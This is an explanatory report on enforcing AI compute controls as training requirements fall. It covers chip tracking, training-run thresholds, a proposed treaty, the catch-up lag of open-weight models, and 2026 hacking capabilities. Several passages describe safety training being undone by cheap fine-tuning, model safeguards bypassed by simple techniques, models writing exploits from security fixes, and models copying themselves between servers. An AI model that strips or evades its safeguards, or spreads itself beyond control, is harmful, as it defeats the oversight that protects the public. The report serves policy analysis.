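# Enforcing limits on AI computing power as capable models come within reach of consumer hardware

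## What compute controls are and why falling requirements threaten them

Compute controls are laws, treaties and trade rules that limit or monitor the computing power ("compute") available for artificial intelligence. The term "compute" can mean either the chips or the calculations they perform. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several research groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the compute anyone may use to develop a new AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the founding statement of this approach.

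These rules depend on the most capable models being trained in data centres with thousands of specialised chips, as they are now. But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. If it falls far enough, a home computer could do work that once required a data centre, and a rule aimed at data centres would not cover it.

### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm measures the errors in its output and makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or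 hundreds of thousands of chips.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more selective set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that a developer deliberately added. Sastry and colleagues report that three researchers spent $200 and used a single graphics processor (GPU) to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published.

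Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to produce answers or actions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Most of the world's AI compute goes to inference because companies with millions of customers run many copies at once, but someone who wants to misuse a model may need just one copy.

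The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", the format in which computers store numbers with fractions. Multiplying 3.7 by 0.52 is one FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) writes FLOP for the total and FLOPS for the speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, reaches about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and researchers often express the capacity of other hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100 running at full speed for a year would deliver about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and Sastry and colleagues assume 30% of it in one of their estimates.

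What a machine can do depends on its memory as well as its speed, because the weights have to fit into memory that the processor can reach quickly. The machine-learning researcher Raschka calculates that the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, shrinks this. Training needs several times as much memory, since the machine must also hold the next adjustment for every weight and a running record that guides later adjustments. With common number formats, a formula from the computer maker Lenovo gives 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for the same model. Lenovo calls this an extreme estimate because it assumes that everything sits in memory at once. The speed of the memory also matters, because a fast processor can spend much of its time waiting for data.

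A gaming PC may therefore run a model that it would struggle to train, even given unlimited time. For the same reason, a regulator might cap memory as well as speed. Barnett mentions a memory limit for unmonitored clusters as one possible response to developers spreading training over many small sites.

### Why regulators turned to compute

AI development draws on data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute the easiest of these to govern.

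Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields and need permits and power contracts. Compute is also excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Algorithms and data can't be restricted this way once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Finally, compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent.

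The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

Compute controls are also attractive because data-centre AI chips are rare, so a rule confined to them leaves nearly all computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

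If the relevant machine shrinks, these properties weaken to different degrees. Detectability is lost first, because only large installations are easy to detect. A PC in a bedroom runs off a household socket and needs no permit. Excludability weakens when the owner is also the user, because there is no cloud company to close the account. Counting still works at the factory and perhaps in the shop, but gets harder with every resale. Concentration holds up best, because the advanced factories that make AI chips also make high-end chips for consumer devices. A government that had lost track of the devices could still reach the firms that supply them.

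Compute is also only a proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at this task after training with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. Sastry and colleagues concede that if small, specialised models like this could do serious harm, compute controls might miss them.

### Controls on runs, clusters and chips

A control on training runs sets a compute threshold, a total in FLOP above which a developer must report the run, ask permission or refrain. A control on clusters requires anyone who owns enough connected chips to declare them or admit inspectors, regardless of how the chips are used. A control on sales determines who may buy chips.

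The US government has tried all three. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required companies to report very large training runs and clusters. The export rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted sales of data-centre chips but largely spared gaming hardware.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines the three in a draft treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs from 10²² FLOP up to that limit. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, about half a million dollars' worth of chips in 2025. New chips would be tracked from the factory onward. The chip limit fits the training limit reasonably well, because 16 H100s at full 16-bit speed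 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and longer in practice.

A limit on training runs does little unless inspectors know where the clusters are, and they can know that only if they know where the chips went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers are learning to split one training run across many locations (distributed training).

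Scher and Thiergart limit what has to be monitored by separating "AI chips" from all others, as US export rules do, and by looking for facilities too weak to matter. But they warn that a government cheating on a treaty would spread its chips thinly, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres; one of their examples has 5,000 chips per site. As computing requirements fall, both exclusions become harder to justify, because smaller sites and more ordinary chips become worth watching.

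### Why the requirement falls

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the fall in requirements to two causes. A dollar buys more operations each year as chip makers pack in more transistors and tailor their designs to AI. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, as better methods or data produce more capability from the same number of operations.

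Their model chains two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and that budget yields a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Hardware progress raises *f*ₕ and algorithmic progress raises *f*ₐ, and an investor benefits from both. The combined effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

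Cheaper hardware and better algorithms affect a legal threshold differently. Cheaper hardware does not change the number of operations needed, so a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train still does, and the rule still covers it on paper. But more people can afford to break the rule, and they can do so with smaller machines. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations, so a developer can obey the threshold and still build a model that it was meant to prevent. Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also keep a developer under the threshold, but it can reproduce only capabilities that the stronger model already has.

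Barnett cites estimates of the algorithmic gain ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, but there is no dispute that compute requirements are falling. Sastry and colleagues themselves wrote that training to a given level becomes "somewhat less governable" each year, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. If requirements fell so far that one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett writes, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

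Compute requirements fall for a given level of capability. Pilz and colleagues point out that the improvements that let a small developer catch up with last year's best model also let a large developer build a better one. The most capable models may therefore need data centres indefinitely. That is reassuring if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but less so if it lies in a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, which may stay dangerous after better models exist.

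### The crossing time

A short formula shows how long it would take for a single device to catch up with a given training run:

T = ln(C/D) / ln(a × h)

T is the number of years until one device can do the training in a year. C is the number of FLOP the training needs today, and D is the number the device delivers in a year of continuous work at its sustained rather than advertised speed. The yearly algorithmic gain is *a*, so if *a* is 3, next year's methods need a third of the FLOP for the same result. The yearly hardware gain is *h*, the factor by which next year's device outperforms this year's device of the same class. That gain matches the gain per dollar in Pilz and colleagues' model only if the device's price stays the same. "ln" is the natural logarithm.

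After *t* years, the training needs C/*a*ᵗ FLOP, and a new device delivers D × *h*ᵗ FLOP in a year. A new device can first complete the training in a year at time T, when these amounts are equal and (*a* × *h*)ᵀ = C/D. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(*a* × *h*) gives the formula.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the training needs a million times what the device delivers in a year. If the combined gain *a* × *h* is 4, the crossing is ten years away; if it is 10, six years. If C turns out to be ten times larger, the crossing comes less than two years later at a combined gain of 4. Disputes over the rate of progress therefore tend to matter more than disputes over the exact size of the training run.

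The formula assumes that both gains stay constant and that the algorithmic gain is as large on small machines as on large ones. It ignores memory and treats the device as working alone, although an owner of ten could link them and multiply D by at most ten. For fine-tuning, C is only the FLOP that the fine-tuning takes. If that is 1% of the original training compute and the combined gain is 4, the date comes a little over three years earlier. Running a model whose weights have been released involves no comparable wait, because a device needs only enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to be useful. Consumer hardware therefore tends to become able to run a given model first, to fine-tune it later and to train an equivalent one last.

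### What a ban would have to watch

If T runs out for a capability that governments have banned, the compute that the ban targets will fit in a home. There are four competing views on what to monitor to enforce the ban: homes, chipmakers, the few developers still working at large scale, or nothing.

Scher and colleagues want states to restrict training, and research that makes it more efficient, while training still needs data centres. Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks governments only to track chips and prepare monitoring now, so that they could impose such limits later. Pilz and colleagues would concentrate oversight on the largest developers, who tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and use the time before those capabilities spread to prepare defences. Sastry and colleagues advise keeping consumer-scale computing out of the controls as far as possible,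 and expect governments to rely more on other tools if ordinary machines become powerful enough to matter. The remaining option is to build the limit into every device, by extending to consumer chips the kind of hardware-enabled verification that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes for AI computing hardware.

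## The case for restricting training while it still needs data centres

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and Barnett's *The Closing Window* both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI's researchers want governments to be able to halt the development of more capable AI until people know how to make it safe, which might take decades. They argue that a halt has to begin while training still requires data centres.

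Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned about artificial superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe that present methods tend to produce systems whose goals differ from their makers', and that a superintelligent system like this would probably kill everyone. They report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and point out that governments regulate nuclear power strictly over risks hundreds of times smaller.

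A halt in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their proposed treaty would therefore have the United States and China lead a coalition, and each could veto the decisions of a shared technical body. They want a halt this strict because they fear human extinction, but most of their reasoning about enforcement would apply to any capability that governments wanted to ban.

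### The limits on training

The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slightly less than the leading open-weight models of 2025 used. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, since anyone can download the weights of many of them, but would ban further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

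To get approval for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer submits the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. The run may use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The body can also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need permission.

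Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute instead and call their thresholds guesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which leave the threshold open. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI's 10²⁴. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP would need only 10²⁴ after a little over six years.

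The MIRI researchers treat this uncertainty as a reason to set the limit low, because governments can later raise a limit that blocks some useful models, but nobody may be able to undo a catastrophe that too high a limit might allow. They also left a margin because they expect better methods to increase what 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve before any treaty takes effect.

The reply is reasonable for anyone who shares their estimate of the danger, but the same reasoning would support a limit of 10²³ as well as 10²⁴. The models that had already passed the limit in 2025 have not caused a catastrophe, which suggests that the danger began somewhere higher with that year's methods. Scher and colleagues agree that their limit is below the level at which they would expect those methods to be dangerous.

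### The limits on clusters and chips

The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites applies to memory (1,280 gigabytes) as well as speed. Owners of larger clusters keep their chips and may use them remotely.

The number 16 is a compromise. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so its owner could train small models but would need two years to break the ban. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would barely affect hobbyists.

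A lower limit would catch more but would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take two years, and the timetable lists a single H100 as "Never". The other proposals that specify a speed begin monitoring at much larger clusters. Miotti and colleagues start at the equivalent of about 100 H100s, and Aguirre starts at 1,000. Scher and colleagues say their own limit might have to fall to 8. Developers might also combine many small clusters for one large training run, which would add pressure for a lower limit.

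Any factory where inspectors cannot track new chips must stop making AI chips, and the coalition may cap total production. Scher and colleagues say today's AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

The draft treaty is less clear about gaming hardware. Its definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and any other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, but it leaves the exact boundary to an annex. Enough gaming cards in one room would therefore probably count as a cluster. Under the draft, states need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of chips outside clusters. The commentary interprets this as covering sales of more than one H100-equivalent.

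### Why the treaty restricts research

Hardware limits alone would not last long. Scher and colleagues reason that if the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so does the size of cluster that inspectors must watch. If the right limit today is 16 H100-equivalents, it would be about five next year, fewer than two the year after, and about 0.6 in the third year. By the treaty's own timetable, authorities would never finish finding machines of that size.

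Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They concede that it is unclear whether governments could monitor such computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" even if it works. They offer no plan for enforcing the ban in people's homes. Instead, they want to restrict research that lowers the computing power needed for dangerous AI, so that it doesn't fall to the level of a consumer computer.

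The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might later extend to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. In the formula for the crossing time, the restrictions on algorithms push *a* towards 1 and those on chips do the same to *h*. If both reached 1, ln(*a* × *h*) would be zero and a single device would never catch up.

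Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from much less data than current models do, and infer that far more efficient methods are possible.

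Researchers need chips for their experiments, but a cap on compute may still leave many of those experiments possible. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total compute behind the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting total compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

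These figures leave out failed experiments, so the true amounts were higher. The hardware behind new innovations has also roughly doubled in speed each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s, and caps will have more effect. But researchers short of compute would learn to use less of it. Barnett concludes that caps would need support from other measures, such as legal restrictions.

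### Verifying a ban on research

A research ban is harder to check than a limit on clusters. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls clusters of eight H100s, Barnett's figure, "effectively undetectable". Since research leaves so little physical trace, inspectors would have to watch people and organisations as well as machines. Scher lists 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, sting operations and automated review of the code at AI companies. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects.

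Scher also sees reasons for optimism. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the leading models, and most of them would obey the law. Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, which nobody has shown, three years of advances would take thirty years at a tenth of the effort.

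Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research group would eventually need a large cluster to test its results. Inspectors there could review the code for unfamiliar methods. However, this safeguard does more to limit dangerous training in data centres than on home computers, because an improvement that works only at large scale is of little use to someone with one machine. The discoveries that would make dangerous training possible at home are those that work on small machines, and researchers could test them without inspectors noticing.

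Automating AI research makes the problem worse. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of this research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project now needs both compute and rare experts, but would then need only compute. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban.

Scher also warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression. Scher and colleagues answer such fears by arguing that the alternative is worse, because without a halt, control over superintelligence might rest with between one and ten people. That comparison supports the treaty only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without it and the treaty would prevent that.

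### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* examines whether governments could still impose a halt later, even if they do not want one today. Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make a halt harder to impose and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
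| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI, including gains from running models for longer | Training spread over many sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development of such a model; its release; release of models that can operate and copy themselves without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refuse inspections; weak deterrence |

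The five developments in the first column all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. A government can at least try to seize chips, but Barnett thinks a very wide spread of AI hardware might be irreversible in practice.

The developments also make one another worse. If governments lose track of many chips, each new algorithm becomes more dangerous because more unmonitored machines can run it. If society comes to depend on AI, politicians will find any restriction harder to defend.

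Barnett adds that governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model is capable enough to speed up AI research by itself. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare early, with measures that would cost relatively little today. New AI chips would report their location and stop working if the owner disabled the reporting. Governments would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power through the cloud. They would also control exports of chipmaking equipment and require developers to report what their models can do.

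The ratings in the table are Barnett's judgements, and some are open to dispute. A company's political influence, for instance, may be harder to reverse than its "reversible" rating suggests. But the case for preparing early depends only on some of the losses being permanent and hard to foresee, and algorithmic progress fits that description well.

### Why a finished model is harder to contain

Barnett's strongest reason for acting before training is that a few GPUs can run a model that took many thousands to train. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte and would fit within the 1,280 gigabytes that the treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster. Anyone with a copy could run such a model without breaking the hardware rules.

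Governments could respond by lowering the cluster limit to the size needed to run the model. Scher and Thiergart note that people can already run small models on a laptop, so governments might have to monitor personal computers if such models ever became catastrophically dangerous.

Even if a developer deleted the model, a rival government would have to assume that it still existed. During training, developers copy the weights onto many chips and save intermediate versions. A developer who promised to delete them all could keep a copy, and even an honest developer could not prove that none remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

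Inference would also be harder to police inside the data centres that inspectors can enter. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors can block training and still allow inference by limiting network speed. That does not help them tell harmless inference from dangerous inference, so they might also have to examine what users ask and what the model answers, or verify that the chips run only approved models.

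Keeping model weights secret is a partial solution. Scher and Thiergart suggest storing them in a few heavily guarded data centres from the start and monitoring all use there. They warn that security able to resist the most capable states could take years to develop. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the weights from spreading if they leaked to a small group, but that preventing their use could be effectively impossible once thousands of people had downloaded them. For dangerous models that can copy themselves between servers, Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

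Models that can do AI research pose a particular problem for the treaty because their owners could use them to discover more efficient training methods. Anyone who learned of those methods would then need less computing power to train a model. The treaty lets people go on using existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could substantially help to create superintelligence. That permission becomes less safe the longer governments wait. An agreement that began after models could do AI research would have to control the use of those models as well as the training of new ones.

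### How long a halt could last

Even a halt that began in time might not last for decades. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country that secretly resumed development late in the pause could therefore advance faster than one that cheated at the start. In the model, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but fewer than six if it resumed after two years.

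The stronger country therefore has less and less time to notice and respond. To deter cheating, both sides must pay for closer monitoring, and at some point that monitoring costs one of them more than it gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. These timings depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they illustrate the mechanism and should not be read as forecasts.

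The MIRI treaty would slow the shrinking of the time to respond in Gan's model, because it allows a cap on chip production and restricts research into better chips. If computing power stopped growing altogether, that time would stop shrinking. But Scher and colleagues intend the cap to leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion", and the treaty has no end date.

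## The case for focusing on the largest developers as capabilities spread

MIRI's researchers want governments to stop the compute needed for capable models from falling. Pilz and colleagues assume that it will keep falling and that dangerous capabilities will spread as it does. They want governments to focus on the few developers with the most compute, who usually reach new capabilities first, and to use the time before others catch up to build defences.

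### The access effect and the performance effect

More efficient training has two effects. The access effect, as Pilz and colleagues call it, is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so developers who already spend heavily can build better models.

Performance here means a measurable score, such as a model's accuracy on test data, and it tends to rise smoothly. A capability is something the model can do in the world, and it can appear suddenly once performance passes a certain level. The developer with the largest budget is normally the first to reach that level.

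A hypothetical example shows both effects. A small developer spends $100,000 on each training run and a large one spends $100 million. The large developer has just reached a dangerous capability, X. Each year, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together quadruple the effective compute that a dollar buys. The table gives each developer's effective compute in units of what $100,000 buys in year 0.

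| Year | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 (reaches X) |
| 1 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 256 | 256,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 (reaches X) | 1,024,000 |

The small developer reaches X in year 5. If a more dangerous capability, Y, needs 50,000 units, the large developer reaches it in year 3 and the small one in year 8. The large developer always has a thousand times as much effective compute, but its models will not be a thousand times as capable, because each increase in compute usually brings a smaller improvement than the last.

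Replacing C/D in the crossing-time formula with the ratio of the two budgets gives the same delay of ln(1,000) / ln(4), or almost exactly five years. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 20 months behind.

In this simple version of the model, budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods, and developers use only AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the large developer in the example doubled its budget every two years, it would have about 5.8 million units in year 5, and the small developer would need a little over six more years to match that. Leaders also share less than they used to. OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4.

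Better algorithms have not led companies to buy less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. One reason is the performance effect, in which better algorithms make very large training runs more rewarding.

The delay also shortens when performance on a task nears its limit, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending on that task gains little and everyone else can catch up. It shortens too if a leader publishes its weights or a thief steals them, because others can then use the model without waiting until they can afford to train one.

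### What governments would do with the lead

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a leading developer's discovery of a capability and its spread the "critical period". They want governments to require the largest developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report worrying results and protect the weights from theft. Governments would then know which dangerous capabilities were likely to spread and could prepare for them.

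This plan still uses compute controls, but only for the largest clusters. Monitoring them shows who can train the most capable models and who can run the most copies of them. A government that monitors only these clusters does not have to track each capability as it spreads to smaller machines. But it must accept that many people will eventually have that capability, so the plan depends on the defences working.

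Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leaders' models for some of these defences. A leading model could find and help repair security flaws before weaker models can exploit them, or detect disinformation that weaker models produce. Even when leaders have no better model than others, they can run more copies of it. Other defences restrict what an attacker needs besides a model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and governments can control laboratory equipment, so that someone who knows how to make a pathogen still can't obtain the materials.

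Companies may have little reason to build such defences on their own, so governments might have to pay for them. Some defences would also need unusual powers. A system that blocks cyberattacks may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human. Protecting people from AI-written manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages, which could be as intrusive as inspecting their computers.

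Governments and developers can also lengthen the critical period. Pilz and colleagues advise developers not to publish the weights of advanced models and to give outside researchers controlled access instead. Heim and Pilz add that governments may sometimes need to limit irresponsible groups' access to compute to gain time.

### How far behind the other developers are

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Many Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models are in roughly this position. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

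Epoch AI doubts that these developers can invent better methods faster than the leaders. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some improvements save more in large training runs than in small ones. The leaders also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

Followers can copy the leaders' methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But leaders can copy too, and they keep improving while a follower's new model trains. Epoch AI expects distillation to help followers most, though probably not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It tentatively concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier.

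They can still stay close behind it. Because anyone can download an open-weight model, the time such models take to match closed ones is a practical measure of the critical period. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measure the lag in hacking alone.

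| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on a stricter test) |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader in December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the US leader in December 2026 | 6 |
| UK AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
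| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |

These delays are much shorter than the 20 months in the simple model. According to Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵, a speculative figure. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference within the margin of error. If algorithms cut the compute requirement threefold a year, Moonshot should have needed over two years to match GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, but it took less than six months. Either algorithms improve faster than that, or followers gain a great deal from the leaders' work.

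The real gap is probably somewhat wider than the table suggests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. It also notes that leading developers don't always release their best models. The critical period can also start before a model's release if its developer tests the model early and warns the government.

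The gap between open and closed models also varies by ability, so no single figure can capture it, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier, but similar in hacking to one from four months earlier.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. *The state of open source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed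 models. Epoch AI also expects the leading developers to gain more from using AI in their own research, because they can run more copies of better models.

A delay of several months may be enough to repair important software, but it is little time to pass a law or change how laboratories buy materials. As soon as a model's weights are public, people with a few data-centre GPUs can run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that similar performance reaches home graphics cards within about a year of its first appearance.

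### Hacking in 2026 as a test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, much as Pilz and colleagues had proposed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

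The head start lasted less than five months. In August Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building complete attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced a two-week delay to strengthen the model's safety controls. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques still got past those controls 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells competing models and so has an interest in this comparison, but UK AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

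The lead-time argument works well for finding flaws, because defenders with a better model and more compute can search more software. Repairing flaws takes longer, since programmers have to check each fix and users have to install it. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need enough time to distribute fixes as well as to find flaws.

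Attackers can also afford many attempts. UK AISI tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length run cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model completed fewer steps. The network had no active defenders, so these results are weak evidence about well-protected companies. But cheap runs reduce the advantage leaders get from being able to run more copies.

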